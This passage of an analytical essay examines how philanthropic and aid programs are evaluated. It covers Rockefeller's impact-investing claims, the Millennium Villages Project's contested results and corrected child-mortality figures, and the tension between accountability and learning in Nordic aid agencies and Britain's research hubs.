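*Unlocking Capital, Activating a Movement* (Jackson and Harji 2012), an evaluation that Rockefeller commissioned from a consulting firm, contains some evidence of both failures. Most of the people the evaluators interviewed said that their organization's own mission and strategy, usually developed well before 2008, had led them to take part. The evaluators offer this as reassurance that grants had not bought the partners' support, but it also suggests that Rockefeller changed the partners' plans less than Kania, Kramer and Russell think. Only 10% of the grants went to organizations based in developing countries, and leaders there saw the effort as essentially American.

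*Working the attractors* borrows a term from mathematics. An attractor is a state, or a set of states, that a system moves toward from many starting points, like the 0.6 at which one of the number sequences in the previous section settled. A mathematician can check that 0.6 is an attractor by changing the value slightly and seeing whether the sequence returns to it. Kania, Kramer and Russell use the word more loosely, for any "people, ideas, resources, or events" that move a social system toward or away from the funder's goal. They say the funder should sense these forces, then amplify the helpful ones and dampen the others.

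If the funder names an attractor only afterwards, the idea cannot be proved wrong, because some force will always have pushed the system wherever it went. To make the idea testable, staff would have to record beforehand which force they had noticed and what they expected to happen if they backed it. The results would count against their judgment if nothing followed, or if the expected change also happened in places where nobody backed that force.

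Rockefeller's staff did part of this. In July 2010, they wrote that government policy was proving central to their work and that they had begun making grants for it. The next year, the US Small Business Administration announced a $1 billion impact investment fund. But several US agencies were already interested in impact investing when Rockefeller turned to policy, so the fund might have appeared anyway.

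*Improving system fitness* means raising the knowledge, effectiveness and resilience of everyone working on a problem, and the trust between them. The idea becomes circular if the only evidence of fitness is that the system reached its goal. In a sidebar, Kania, Kramer and Russell describe a study that avoids this problem. Anthony Bryk and his colleagues measured trust among teachers, parents and principals in 400 Chicago elementary schools, separately from test results. Schools where trust improved recorded gains of 8% in reading and 20% in math over five years. Rising scores may have increased trust rather than the reverse, but the study could have found that trust and scores were unrelated.

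The article's main example of fitness has no such measure. Bloomberg Philanthropies gave $6 million a year to C-40, a network of big-city mayors. According to Kania, Kramer and Russell, its 63 member cities have taken 4,734 climate actions and are on track to cut annual carbon dioxide emissions by 1.3 billion tons by 2030. They call this "a stunning global impact" for a network with a budget of $9 million. But cities build bike lanes and tighten building codes for many reasons. A comparison with similar cities outside the network would show whether membership made any difference.

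### Rockefeller's three-quarters

Rockefeller launched its five-year, $42 million impact-investing initiative in 2008. Kania, Kramer and Russell report that $6 billion of new capital went into impact investments over the next four years. They attribute three-quarters of this growth directly to the foundation's efforts, and conclude that every dollar it spent brought in about $100. They add that Rockefeller did this without an initial formal theory of change or a logic model that predicted specific outcomes.

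This is a very precise attribution claim. Earlier in the same article, they criticize strategic philanthropy for assuming that people can predict, attribute and repeat outcomes. Three-quarters of $6 billion is $4.5 billion, or about 107 times $42 million. To get the hundred-to-one ratio, they therefore credit Rockefeller with all of that money, as if none of it would have been invested otherwise.

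Jackson and Harji's evaluation is evidently the source, since it has both the total of nearly $6 billion and the "decisive" role that the article quotes. Its closest figure to three-quarters is 70%, which is a count of funds and deals. The evaluators judge that 14 of the 20 they selected "benefited" from the initiative through a relationship, research, a grant or an investment. They call its contribution "especially influential" in only five. Adding up the amounts in their list gives the following shares.

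| Funds and deals counted | Number | Total | Share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| All those listed | 20 | $5.85 billion | 100% |
| Those that "benefited" | 14 | $3.99 billion | 68% |
| The same, without Big Society Capital and two funds launched in 2007 | 11 | $2.78 billion | 48% |
| Those where the initiative was "especially influential" | 5 | $0.95 billion | 16% |

The third row leaves out two funds that existed before the initiative began. It also leaves out Big Society Capital, a British institution that finances charities and social enterprises. Big Society Capital grew out of a decade of work in Britain, and the evaluators write that they cannot conclude that Rockefeller's role in creating it was decisive. About 70% of the $3.99 billion in the second row comes from deals where the only link the evaluators name is a relationship.

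Saying that people "benefit" from someone's help is also a much weaker claim than saying they depend on it. For example, the list includes a $25 million African agriculture fund set up by USAID, the bank J.P. Morgan and the Gates, Gatsby and Rockefeller foundations. If each of the five backers took credit for the whole fund, their claims would total $125 million.

The list is a selection of examples that leaves out some large lenders, so it doesn't measure the growth of the market either. Nearly half of the $5.85 billion belongs to three government-backed programs announced in 2011, including Big Society Capital, which did not expect to make its first investment until 2012. Most of the three programs' money could hardly have gone "into impact investments" by the time the evaluators counted it.

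Jackson and Harji write that leaders in the field agreed the initiative had been "decisive" in building understanding of impact investing and support for it. They credit it with defining the field and leading the creation of its basic institutions, such as an investors' network and a set of reporting standards, but say that others took the lead in raising capital. Kania, Kramer and Russell's boldest number is therefore about raising capital, for which the evaluators gave Rockefeller less credit.

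Even the report's praise should be discounted somewhat, because 78 of the 108 people the evaluators interviewed were grantees (50), partners (18) or foundation staff (10). Still, outsiders wrote the report and criticized the foundation on several points, so ImpactAlpha, a trade publication, was a little harsh in calling it a "self-assessment". The evaluators also used contribution analysis, and their claim that Rockefeller helped create the field looks well supported.

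A much smaller number might have justified the grants. If the initiative made each of the 14 deals ten percentage points more likely, it brought in an expected $400 million, or nearly ten times its budget. An evaluator could look for evidence of this by asking the people behind each fund what they would have done, and when, if Rockefeller had not been involved. But capital was only a means to the initiative's stated aim of improving the lives of poor and vulnerable people. Jackson and Harji found a few encouraging cases, such as loans to farmers' cooperatives in Nicaragua, and expected that a full body of evidence on social impact would take another ten years.

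The claim that Rockefeller had no theory of change is true only in a narrow sense. The evaluators agree that it had not set out a detailed, formal one, and they drew the diagram themselves. But from the start, the initiative rested on a stated hypothesis that investment was held back mainly by a lack of intermediaries and of leadership for collective action. In 2010, the team wrote down indicators, with targets for 2011 and 2020. Rockefeller changed its tactics, such as by turning from slow-moving institutional investors to wealthy families, but the evaluators describe it as "steadfast" in following the strategy its board first approved. If the initiative was a success, much of the credit belongs to ordinary strategic philanthropy.

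### What learning would consist of

Kania, Kramer and Russell also write that with complex problems, learning from past efforts does not necessarily lead to better results. Taken literally, this is hard to dispute, because learning does not guarantee better results with vaccines either. If they mean that experience is no guide at all, they contradict their own article, which uses Rockefeller's experience to argue that other foundations should adopt emergent strategy, and Bryk's findings to argue for building trust.

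Rockefeller's delay in working on policy is a good test case. Kania, Kramer and Russell say that nobody could have anticipated the opening for policy change when the initiative began. Jackson and Harji, who evaluated the initiative, call the delay "curious" and conclude that it should have engaged with policy sooner. Policy was well known to have been central to the two nearest precedents, microfinance and American community development finance. A US law had been driving bank capital into low-income communities for more than thirty years.

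Both accounts are partly right. Nobody in 2007 could have predicted that a financial crisis and two sympathetic governments would arrive together, but a foundation could have known that policy usually matters when a field like this grows. Learning about a complex problem would then mean learning what tends to matter and how long it tends to take, which is useful even though it doesn't give exact steps to follow. A foundation that had learned this would have made a few policy grants at the start to be ready for an opening. Donors had also paid for microfinance's standards body for nearly two decades, which was a reason to expect that Rockefeller's new rating system would need subsidies for a long time, as it did.

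A reviewer can look for failures of this kind of learning in foundations' records of what they decided and why. If foundations that study earlier attempts repeat the same avoidable mistakes as those that don't, their learning is not working.

### The replies

Few of the respondents defended rigid plans. Darren Walker, the president of the Ford Foundation, wrote that the field was stuck in a "false choice" between strategic grantmakers and undisciplined ones. *Designing for Emergence* (Darling, Sparkes Guber and colleagues, 2019) summarizes him as wanting funders to keep focusing on outcomes without being doctrinaire about how to reach them. Peter Frumkin, a scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, complained that the article had set up a straw man, a "hermetically sealed" approach that plods toward its goals whatever happens. His complaint isn't quite fair, because some grantees had experienced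 something close to that approach. Walker recalled that as a grantee he had sometimes felt "imprisoned by logic frameworks", and the Chilean judicial reformers had to fight their donors over small changes.

Frumkin's other, more serious objection is that much of what decides whether a foundation reaches its goal lies outside its control, however adaptive it is. A funder that improves teaching still can't control school budgets, bus schedules or the local economy. It has to choose which part of the problem to work on and accept that the rest will add noise. Frumkin thinks emergent strategy offers "a bit too much false hope" here. The objection also weakens the Rockefeller story, because the financial crisis and the friendly governments were noise of this kind that happened to help.

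Mark Speich of the Vodafone Foundation agreed with the article about the problem but did not see its solution as a new strategy. He thought the article described what any prudent foundation manager does every day, namely "adaptive tactics and sound judgment". Jackson and Harji's account of a team that changed its tactics but kept its strategy supports his view. Katherine Fulton, whose Monitor Institute had received $1.1 million from the Rockefeller initiative, was more favorable, but said the article only hinted at what its approach would require in practice.

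Nelson, who had worked in international development, made the most useful defense of logic models. She pointed out that planning tools exist "to simplify, not represent complexity", so they can't be faulted for leaving things out. Development agencies have criticized the logframe for years but kept using it, because the more elaborate diagrams proposed as replacements were even harder to apply. She also argued that complexity strengthens the case for shared indicators, because a common list is more valuable when many governments, donors and charities work on health in one country.

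Nelson also doubts that strategic philanthropy has failed, because too few organizations define and measure clear goals "to produce evidence that their efforts are failing". Kania, Kramer and Russell had cited years of disappointment among their clients. But if a foundation never said what it expected, its disappointment doesn't show whether its plan was wrong or it hoped for too much. Nelson goes too far when she says that the impact-investing effort had no particular outcome for people in mind, since it had a stated aim. It would have been more defensible to say that the effort had little evidence of achieving that aim.

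In their friendly rejoinder, Kania, Kramer and Russell accept that much of their advice is common sense, though they think few foundations act on it, and they defend their new vocabulary as worth the extra jargon. They also agree that precision is often oversold and warn against "false levels of precision" in plans and outcomes, but they do not mention their own figure of three-quarters. Their reply to Frumkin is less convincing. They treat his point about boundaries as another way of describing attractors, but he was describing the limits of what a funder can influence, and they think a funder can influence attractors.

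They also quote Zia Khan, a vice president at the Rockefeller Foundation itself, who asked when a failure to reach goals is a natural result of working in a complex system and when it is due to poor implementation. They call the tension behind this question a central challenge for even the most sophisticated funders, but they don't answer it. Khan's question matters more than most of the others because a foundation that cannot answer it can blame the system for every failure. A foundation could answer it by recording beforehand what good implementation involves (whom staff will consult, which signals they will watch, when they will review the plan) and then checking whether staff did these things. If they did and the results were still poor, the foundation would have some reason to blame either the system or its own idea.

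Darling and colleagues later tried to make emergence testable. They compared seven initiatives and proposed that if leaders hold to a clear shared goal, let partners on the ground test their own ways of reaching it, and help them learn from each other's results, the whole system will achieve lasting results greater than the sum of its parts. This prediction could be proved false, but someone would first have to define "greater than the sum of its parts". Testing it would also require new cases, because the proposal was based on these seven.

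One of their partners, the McCune Charitable Foundation in New Mexico, chose a more concrete sign of success, which was that grantees would start joint projects themselves and then invite funders in. When several grantees asked McCune to organize a meeting with other funders, it declined but promised to attend if they organized one. Eleven months later, they held a meeting with 52 nonprofits and 11 funders. They could easily have never organized it, so the meeting is good evidence that grantees had begun to take the lead. It does not yet do much to test McCune's larger hypothesis that collaboration will make New Mexico's communities more resilient and prosperous.

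### Kramer's later position

In 2014, Kramer and his co-authors still thought that strategic philanthropy worked well for simple and complicated problems, which received the vast majority of philanthropic money. Ten years later, in *Where Strategic Philanthropy Went Wrong*, he and the author Steve Phillips argued that dramatic advances in its scale and sophistication had not improved social conditions nationally, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review's summary. They proposed "empowerment philanthropy", which would help people find their own solutions and help secure an effective multiracial democracy. Kramer was still the board chair of FSG, which publicized the article and held a webinar on it in June 2024.

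Foundations can change their doctrine more easily than the organizations they fund can. In the Nonprofit Quarterly in 2014, William Schambra imagined how the emergent-strategy article would read to the director of a small nonprofit who had just brought home an armload of grant paperwork.

The 2024 claim is easier to test than most of what Kramer and his co-authors wrote in 2014, because national statistics on poverty, health and schooling could have shown an improvement. But it has the same weakness as the Rockefeller figure, because both depend on an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. Kramer's 2014 article gave a foundation most of the credit for a market's growth, and his 2024 article faults strategic philanthropy for the lack of improvement in the country. A reply in the same journal calls the 2024 verdict premature and says it lacks compelling evidence. Conditions might have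 worsened without the foundations' work, and foundations are small next to governments and the economy, so a flat national trend reveals little about what their grants did.

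## The Millennium Villages Project

The Millennium Villages Project was a ten-year attempt to end extreme poverty in parts of rural Africa. Its early results, like Rockefeller's impact-investing figures, depended on a guess about what would have happened without the project, but in this case outsiders eventually checked the guess.

In 2000, world leaders adopted targets for 2015, such as halving extreme poverty, that became known as the Millennium Development Goals. Jeffrey Sachs, a Columbia University economist, directed the UN's plan for meeting them and then led the Millennium Villages Project, which was meant to show that the plan worked. The project began in Sauri, Kenya, in 2004, and by the end of 2006 it had 14 sites in ten countries. Columbia's Earth Institute ran it with the UN Development Program and the charity Millennium Promise.

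Project staff subsidized fertilizer and seeds, built schools and clinics, gave out bednets, abolished clinic fees, dug wells, and extended roads and power lines, all at the same time. The idea was that very poor villages are trapped in poverty because they can't afford the investments that would let them grow, and that a large push in all these areas would get them out.

*The Millennium Villages Project* (Mitchell, Gelman and colleagues, 2018) reports that spending in the core villages from all sources averaged $132 per person per year in the first half of the project and $109 in the second. The project's own share fell from $66 to $25. These figures exclude headquarters staff. The economists Michael Clemens and Gabriel Demombynes, who became the project's most persistent critics, put the cost at $150 per villager per year in *When Does Rigorous Impact Evaluation Make a Difference* (2010),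 roughly what a villager earned in a year. Donors including the Soros Foundation and the UN later committed another $72 million for a second phase.

The project said it would show that people in Africa's poorest rural regions could lift themselves out of extreme poverty in five years. That claim had a specific outcome and deadline, so it could be proved wrong. There was also reason to doubt it, because donors had tried similar packages since the 1970s. The World Bank concluded that one of them, which had covered areas including Sauri's part of Kenya, "had no sustained impact on farmers".

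### Why the project had no control group

Gelman, Mitchell and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling evaluations of the Millennium Villages Project*, give two reasons why the project's leaders did not plan a randomized trial. The first was that earlier studies, often trials, had already shown that the individual interventions worked. The open question was whether anyone could deliver them together on budget and on time, and a control group doesn't help answer that. The second was that the project lacked the money to work with comparison villages, especially if it was going to offer them the same package later.

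Sachs co-wrote that account, which appeared 15 years after the decision, but older documents are broadly consistent with it. The project's 2009 evaluation protocol also describes the components as already proven, and lists feasibility, political support and ethics among the considerations in choosing sites. In *The New Transparency in Development Economics*, Clemens and Demombynes (2013) quote Sachs as saying in 2006 that it was "ethically not possible" to measure people intensively without also helping them.

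The original reasons were mainly cost, ethics and confidence in the components. Complexity became a prominent reason in 2011, when Sachs and his colleague Prabhjot Singh answered a critic. They wrote that communities have "no true controls" because life changes everywhere, and that the project had no simple blueprint because villagers and staff learned by doing. They also wrote that setting up "a very complex project" had taken priority over finding comparison villages.

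World Bank economist David McKenzie went through their reply line by line in the bank's *Jeff Sachs, the Millennium Villages Project, and Misconceptions about Impact Evaluation*. He pointed out that controls are needed because things change everywhere, and that a before-and-after comparison would be enough if nothing else changed. He also denied that learning by doing rules out a trial, since the "treatment" can be whatever the project's staff decide to do as they go along. He took more seriously their point that neighboring villages might copy the project and so make it look less effective than it was, and thought this called for a design that measured copying.

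The earlier reasons are stronger but also have problems. Proof that each component works doesn't show that the package starts lasting growth, which was the project's stated aim. As for ethics, the project could not afford to help every village in Africa, so some would go untreated whether or not anyone surveyed them. The project also started surveying comparison villages itself in the third year.

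This case is therefore weak evidence that complexity framing makes claims untestable. The project set numerical targets, and its leaders turned to complexity late, to defend a decision they had made on other grounds. It is better evidence for the complaint about conduct, because the leaders used complexity to argue against running a feasible test.

### Trends inside and outside the villages

In June 2010, the project published results from five sites after three years. It compared each site only with its own past and called the changes "impacts". Clemens and Demombynes took the three sites for which they could find suitable national survey data and subtracted the change in the surrounding rural region from the change at the site. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that without the project, the site would have followed the regional trend.

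In Sauri, the share of households with a mobile phone rose from 10% to 40%, and the project listed this among its "biggest impacts" there. But phone ownership rose just as much in the surrounding region. The share of small children in Sauri who slept under treated bednets rose by 52 percentage points, 21 more than in the region. In Pampaida, Nigeria, access to improved sanitation rose by 28 points, only 2 more than in the region. Stunting among small children there fell by 35 points, 29 more than in the region.

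Clemens and Demombynes later estimated the project's effect, across all the indicators and sites, at roughly half of what it had claimed. They cautioned that their own method was not rigorous either. The project had chosen places with political support and community involvement, which might have improved faster anyway. It had also looked for places where many children were malnourished. Stunting in Pampaida started at 78%, far above the regional level, and unusually bad figures tend to move back toward the average on their own.

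The project replied that the comparison was misleading because other organizations were doing similar work in the surrounding regions. Clemens and Demombynes answered that the villages would have received some of that help without the project, so the right question was what the project added to it. They were right, but the comparison doesn't measure the full effect of the help itself. If bednets save lives everywhere, a comparison between two areas that both have them will show little effect.

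### The error about child deaths

In May 2012, the medical journal The Lancet published the project's results on its main outcome, deaths of children under five. *The effect of an integrated multisector model* (Pronyk, Muniz et al., 2012) reported that child mortality at nine sites had fallen by 7.8% a year, three times the 2.6% rate in rural areas nationally.

Two days later, Demombynes and Prydz, in *The Millennium Villages Project Impacts on Child Mortality*, showed that both numbers were wrong for this purpose. The "before" figure covered the five years before the project started, so its midpoint was two and a half years before the start. The "after" figure covered the project's first three years, so its midpoint was one and a half years after the start. The midpoints are four years apart, but Pronyk and colleagues had divided by three. A fall from 113 to 89 deaths per 1,000 births is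 7.8% a year over three years, but 5.9% over four.

The 2.6% figure came mostly from years before the project began, and child mortality had since started to fall much faster. In the latest surveys, the average decline in the nine countries was 6.4% a year. Child mortality had therefore fallen slightly more slowly in the project's villages than in those countries overall.

Pronyk withdrew the claim, calling it "unwarranted", according to Straight Statistics' *Development gurus forced to eat humble pie*, and The Lancet posted a corrected version within two weeks of publication. Sachs conceded that the critics were right to insist on national trends from comparable periods. The critics could check the claim only because the national survey data were public. They had asked for the project's own data in 2011, and the reply implied a wait of seven or eight years.

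The correction left in place another of the paper's findings, that child mortality had fallen by 30 deaths per 1,000 births relative to comparison villages, which the project had added in its third year. But this estimate depends on mortality in the comparison villages having risen from 90 to 96 while it was dropping quickly in the countries as a whole. If those villages had followed the national trend, they would have ended at about 69, and the project's advantage would have been about 4 deaths per 1,000. Mortality in the comparison villages may really have risen, but the villages may also have been a poor match, or the numbers may have been noisy.

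Other results in the paper show that a simple before-and-after comparison would have been misleading. An index of household wealth rose by 19 points in the project's villages, but it rose by about 20 in the comparison villages.

Pronyk and colleagues also wrote that they could not say exactly why fewer children had died, because the project was "a complex intervention operating across many sectors". This is a fair use of complexity, because when a dozen things change at once, researchers can still find out whether more children lived, even though they cannot tell which change saved them.

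### The 2018 evaluation

In 2014, the project brought in Shira Mitchell, a statistician, to design a new evaluation. Since nobody had set up a control group in 2005, she and her colleagues had to construct one. They divided each country into areas the size of the project's core site and looked for areas that had resembled it before the project began. They compared areas using maps of soil, climate, population and travel time to the nearest city and, in seven of the ten countries, old survey data on wealth, education and health. They then drew villages at random from the best matches, usually five per country. To prevent anyone from influencing the draw, they announced beforehand that a future value of the Nasdaq stock index would determine it. They also registered their plan before collecting the data.

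In 2015, survey teams visited about 300 households in each project site and the same number in its comparison villages. Counting only statistically significant differences, the project's villages did better on 30 of 40 outcomes and worse on none. The table below shows a few results next to the project's targets.

| Outcome in 2015 | Project villages | Comparison villages | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
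| Households with a bednet | 94% | 68% | 90% |
| Pregnant women tested for HIV | 95% | 67% | 90% |
| Mothers with at least one skilled prenatal visit | 96% | 85% | 80% |
| Farming households using mineral fertilizer | 66% | 33% | 80% |
| One-year-olds immunized against measles | 79% | 67% | 90% |
| People living on less than $1.25 a day | 60% | 60% | Half the 1990 share |

The project met 10 of the 31 targets and missed 16, and the results for the other five were too uncertain to tell. But whether a target was met is weak evidence of the project's effect. The comparison villages passed the target for prenatal visits without the project's help. Fertilizer use in the project's villages missed its target even though it was double that in the comparison villages. The original plan was to judge the project by its targets alone, which would have made prenatal care look like a success and fertilizer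 like a failure, although the project probably made more difference to fertilizer.

Child mortality was 62 per 1,000 births in the project's villages and 85 in the comparison villages, a difference of 23 (95% interval 6 to 40). So the project may well have saved children's lives, even though its 2012 claim was wrong. The project had promised to solve poverty in five years, but it had no detectable effect on poverty as measured by consumption. Families in its villages did own more assets.

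The matching was done well, but it had gaps. Mitchell and colleagues had no measure of political support or community involvement, the two advantages that had worried Clemens and Demombynes. The estimated effects were largest in Nigeria, Ethiopia and Tanzania, the three countries where the evaluators could match only on geography. The project might have worked best there, but the comparison villages might also have been worse off from the start.

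### The project's defense

In *Lessons from the Millennium Villages Project*, Sachs wrote that the evaluation reinforced the UN plan's main message, that "a small amount of funding goes far". That is a reasonable reading of the evaluation for health and farming.

Results were less favorable in northern Ghana, where the project opened its last site in 2012. The British government paid for an independent evaluation there, with comparison villages chosen at the start. Masset and two colleagues found that the effects were mostly small or null. Masset later wrote the paper on complex interventions that used Educate! as an example.

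Gelman and colleagues argue that the two evaluations don't conflict. The Ghanaian site ran for less than five years, and the first two or three went into building clinics and hiring staff. Results from one site are also noisy, and an effect that is not statistically significant may still be real. They add that incomes at the site rose but consumption did not, probably because families put the money into livestock. If that is right, their consumption should have risen later, which another survey could check.

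These are reasonable points, but the one about time is harder to accept from a project that had promised results in five years. Gelman and colleagues say that nobody involved in the Ghanaian site expected to meet the goals that quickly. They also describe the project as a test of whether integrated rural development is feasible, and count delivering so many services at low cost as perhaps its main achievement. That achievement looks real but is much smaller than the "self-sustaining economic growth" the project had advertised. Gelman and colleagues still conclude that leaving out a controlled comparison at the start was "a shortcoming". Bendavid, a Stanford physician quoted in Stanford FSI's *The fog of development*, called it "a wasted opportunity".

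### What a comparison from the start would have added

Clemens and Demombynes proposed pairing similar village clusters and randomly choosing which one in each pair got the package. Surveying 300 households in each cluster at the start and after 5, 10 and 15 years would cost $240,000 per pair, using a deliberately high estimate of $100 per household per survey. That is 16% of the $1.5 million they give as the cost of the package for one village. The project was already surveying the treated villages, which account for half of the survey cost, so adding the comparison villages would have cost about 8% of the package. The project's leaders felt they should give the comparison villages the package later, which would have cost far more, so much of the disagreement about cost is about whether researchers owe something to the people they only survey.

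For this price, the project could have tested its five-year promise after five years. It would also have learned whether its villages were already ahead in 2005 and whether its effects grew or shrank as its spending fell. Mitchell and colleagues could not determine either, because they had no earlier data from their comparison villages. The survey after 15 years might have mattered most, because a similar package in southwestern China raised incomes while it lasted, but five years after it ended, living standards had improved just as much in the villages that never received it.

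Fourteen pairs might have been too few to detect modest effects. Clemens and Demombynes calculate that reliably detecting a ten-point change in an outcome like school attendance would take 23 pairs without baseline data. Collecting baseline data could substantially reduce that number, but they don't say by how much. The trial could not have measured the effect at any single site, or shown whether a government could run the program as well as Columbia did. It also would not have shown whether the money could have done more good elsewhere. Bednets cost about $10 per household to make and deliver, while the northern Ghana site cost about $4,500 per household.

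It also would not have tested the idea behind the project's design, that the interventions do more together than separately. Mitchell and colleagues call their results "consistent with an integrated rural development approach", but the results are just as consistent with a dozen separate programs, some of which worked. To tell the difference, researchers would have to give some villages only fertilizer, others only clinics, and others both. The sanitation trial in Bangladesh did this with six packages and needed 720 small clusters.

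## Learning and accountability in aid agencies and research hubs

The Millennium Villages Project mostly evaluated itself until outsiders objected, whereas many aid agencies pay outside consultants to write independent reports. These reports are meant to show taxpayers what their money achieved and to help agency staff improve. People who use complexity framing often doubt that one report can do both. They argue that when nobody can predict results, judging people by results will discourage them from experimenting, so funders should ask what a program has learned. If they are right, demanding a test of every claim would discourage experimentation, but if they are wrong, funders would be accepting "we learned a lot" as another answer that fits any outcome.

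### Four positions

In *Confronting the Contradiction*, Reinertsen, Bjørkdahl and McNeill (2017) studied forty years of aid evaluation in Sweden and Norway. They read 20 evaluation reports closely, went through old manuals and newsletters, and interviewed seven senior evaluation officials, five of them Swedish. They also sorted the literature into four positions on how accountability and learning relate.

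1. *They support each other.* Agencies' own manuals usually take this view. The manual of Sida, the Swedish aid agency, points out that managers can use an evaluation to improve a program while the public uses the same one to judge it.
2. *They conflict, but good design can reconcile them.* One proposal is to make programs answer to recipients and peers as well as donors, because accountability in those directions is easier to combine with learning.
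3. *More of one means less of the other.* The World Bank's evaluation department found that the bank's self-evaluations had to produce ratings that someone could add up across projects. This shaped their content and timing and made them less useful for learning.
4. *Nobody can combine them.* Eyben, an academic critic, blames the whole apparatus of targets and plans. When the UN report behind the Millennium Villages called for more coherent planning, she compared this to prescribing brandy for a hangover.

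Practitioners mostly hold the first view, and independent academics mostly hold the last. This is unsurprising, since an agency that commissions one report for two audiences needs to believe the report can serve both.

Reinertsen and colleagues began with the fourth position as their hypothesis and ended up at the third. They found that one evaluation may serve both learning and accountability within a single project. It is much harder for a whole agency to learn from its evaluations, and they concluded that accountability crowds out learning at that level. In a 2022 article, Reinertsen, Bjørkdahl and McNeill again concluded that pursuing both purposes involves trade-offs, which agencies should acknowledge.

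### What the evaluation reports contained

The 20 reports did well at establishing what had happened and whom to praise or blame, but much worse at saying what to do next. For example, a 1985 report on a Norwegian fisheries project at Lake Turkana in Kenya found that the project had largely failed. Most of its recommendations concerned how the project was organized and how aid officers worked with local staff, although its own account suggested that a main cause was the drought that was drying up the lake. A 2007 report on Norwegian support for electricity in Nepal and Mozambique named a lack of political will as a major cause of failure, and then recommended that the two countries implement their existing anti-corruption measures.

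Two Swedish reports on health aid to Vietnam, five years apart, raised concerns that the country depended too much on aid, and both recommended that Sweden stay. The later one argued that leaving would waste Sweden's advantage as a trusted partner. The reasons to stay may have been good, but neither report explained why they outweighed the concern about dependence.

A 2007 report on Swedish health aid to Angola is the most relevant to complexity framing. It repeatedly attributes the program's failure to the country's long war, probably correctly, but spends only half a page out of 140 on whether health aid can work at all during a war. The report uses the surrounding system to explain the failure but draws almost no conclusion about where Sweden should spend its money next, and a donor that explains failures this way can keep repeating them indefinitely.

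Reinertsen and colleagues trace much of this to the terms of reference, the contract an agency gives its evaluators. In their sample, these documents detailed how to record what had happened but not how to develop recommendations. They also gave evaluators little scope to consider causes outside the program.

That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. Weak recommendations might also come from hurried consultants, or from reluctance to tell a client to close a program. Several of the officials said better methods would solve the problem. To show that accountability was the cause, someone would have to compare evaluations that had both purposes with similar ones meant only for learning. The sample had only one report with a strongly learning-oriented design, a 2011 evaluation of support for children's rights. Its contract asked the evaluators to involve everyone affected,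 including children, but they ran short of time and mostly involved aid staff and officials.

### Why judgment from outside discourages candor

Learning and accountability require different procedures, so the case for a trade-off between them doesn't depend only on those reports. In 1996 the evaluation scholar Basil Cracknell explained that an agency that wants to account for its work should pick projects at random, or at least a fair cross-section, and have outsiders evaluate them. An agency that wants to learn should look for projects in trouble and have its own staff study them, so that the knowledge stays within the agency. A random sample might include very few troubled projects, but studying only those would make the agency look worse than it is.

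Independence makes a favorable report more believable, but it also changes what people are willing to tell the evaluators. Local evaluations often come just before a donor decides whether to renew a program, so the organizations running it expect an audit and become anxious. One official who had also worked as an evaluator said such distrust made the job much harder. The evaluation scholar Robert Picciotto, quoted in the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Independent Evaluation and the Tension Between Accountability and Learning*, warns that when evaluators become adversaries, they lose access to the unwritten knowledge they need. One of the Nordic officials suggested holding the evaluation after the renewal decision. Another objected that an evaluation is worth less if it comes too late to affect a decision.

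Fixing the questions in a contract beforehand has a similar drawback. It stops anyone from quietly dropping the embarrassing ones, which protects against after-the-fact stories like the research director's. But evaluators who discover halfway through that a different question matters more have neither the time nor the authority to pursue it.

The lessons may also reach the wrong people or arrive late. The consultants learn the most from an evaluation, and then they leave. One official complained that the officer responsible for a program had often moved to another post before the evaluation was finished. Another said that the Norwegian foreign ministry's capacity to absorb reports was "zero". These remarks come from a handful of experienced people, so they can't establish how often evaluations fail to inform the decisions they were meant for.

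Pressure from outside can also speed up learning. According to the Independent Evaluation Office of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the fund's internal evaluator, managers and staff have occasionally acted on a problem before a report about it came out. They may have wanted to blunt the criticism, but if they fixed the problem, the threat of accountability still improved the fund's work.

The Nordic systems also provide less accountability than the argument assumes. In Norway, the foreign ministry must respond formally to a central evaluation within six weeks and report on its progress within a year. If it does neither, the evaluation department can only publish that fact on its website. Sida's controller also has few ways to enforce a follow-up plan. Aid workers have reason to worry about newspapers and hostile politicians, and in 2013 a new Norwegian government announced that evaluations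 should have financial consequences. But a system like this can make people defensive without making anyone act on evaluation findings.

### Twelve research hubs

Britain's Global Challenges Research Fund put £1.5 billion into research on the problems of poorer countries. It gave twelve hubs £13 million to £15 million each over five years to bring together researchers from many disciplines and countries. The hubs resemble the research director's group on a much larger scale, and their funder described part of their work as complex.

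The funder wanted a draft theory of change with each proposal and a full one within six months of the start. At the proposal stage, its guidance was a two-page document that suggested a simple chain from inputs to impacts. Later guidance was more thoughtful and separated results that a hub could influence directly, for which fairly linear methods might work, from later changes in policy and practice, which would need methods suited to complexity. But it didn't explain how to draw a theory of change for those changes.

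Chapman, Boodhoo and colleagues (2023), in *Theory of Change in Complex Research for Development Programmes*, examined how this worked over the first two and a half years. They collected documents from all twelve hubs and interviewed 13 people from ten of them. Three of the five authors had worked on evaluation for one of the hubs, which gave them good access but a stake in the subject.

Only one hub did explicit system mapping, in which project partners use software to draw the pathways, including feedback loops, by which their work might have an effect. Its managers found the maps essential for setting more specific goals as early studies came in. But the maps took a lot of work, the hub had to hire someone to help with evaluation, and it eventually added a simpler, linear account of its "big wins" for reporting.

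Lack of time, money and expertise held the others back. Interviewees from eight hubs said they lacked the capacity for this work, and those from four said they had too little time. In three hubs, managers were surprised to learn that evaluation was their job, and one said the budget had no money for it because "we never realised that was part of the deal". This was avoidable, because while the hubs were still being planned, ICAI's *Global Challenges Research Fund*, a review by Britain's aid watchdog, had suggested bringing in specialists in monitoring and evaluation.

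The interviews also contain some direct evidence that accountability made people's written plans less ambitious. One manager said that researchers wrote down "obvious and achievable" goals instead of the bolder ones they talked about. Staff at that hub relaxed only when the funder confirmed in writing that they could revise their plan every year. At another hub, somebody told a newcomer not to revise an unhelpful theory of change too much because the funder had already approved it.

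Some researchers objected that they could not describe the long-term impact of research they had not yet done. Nobody can know the findings beforehand, but a team that asks for £13 million can usually say who might use them and what those people would do differently.

One hub refused to produce a logframe, even though the funder required one. Its interviewee explained that "change is not linear", that it moves in more than one direction and that the countries involved were too different. The hub could still have stated testable expectations, either by making a different prediction for each country or by listing several possible routes to a new policy and the officials who would have to be involved in each. Most of the other hubs combined a logframe with a theory of change. Five found that the tools worked well together, and two relied mainly on the logframe.

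### Did nested theories make claims easier to refute?

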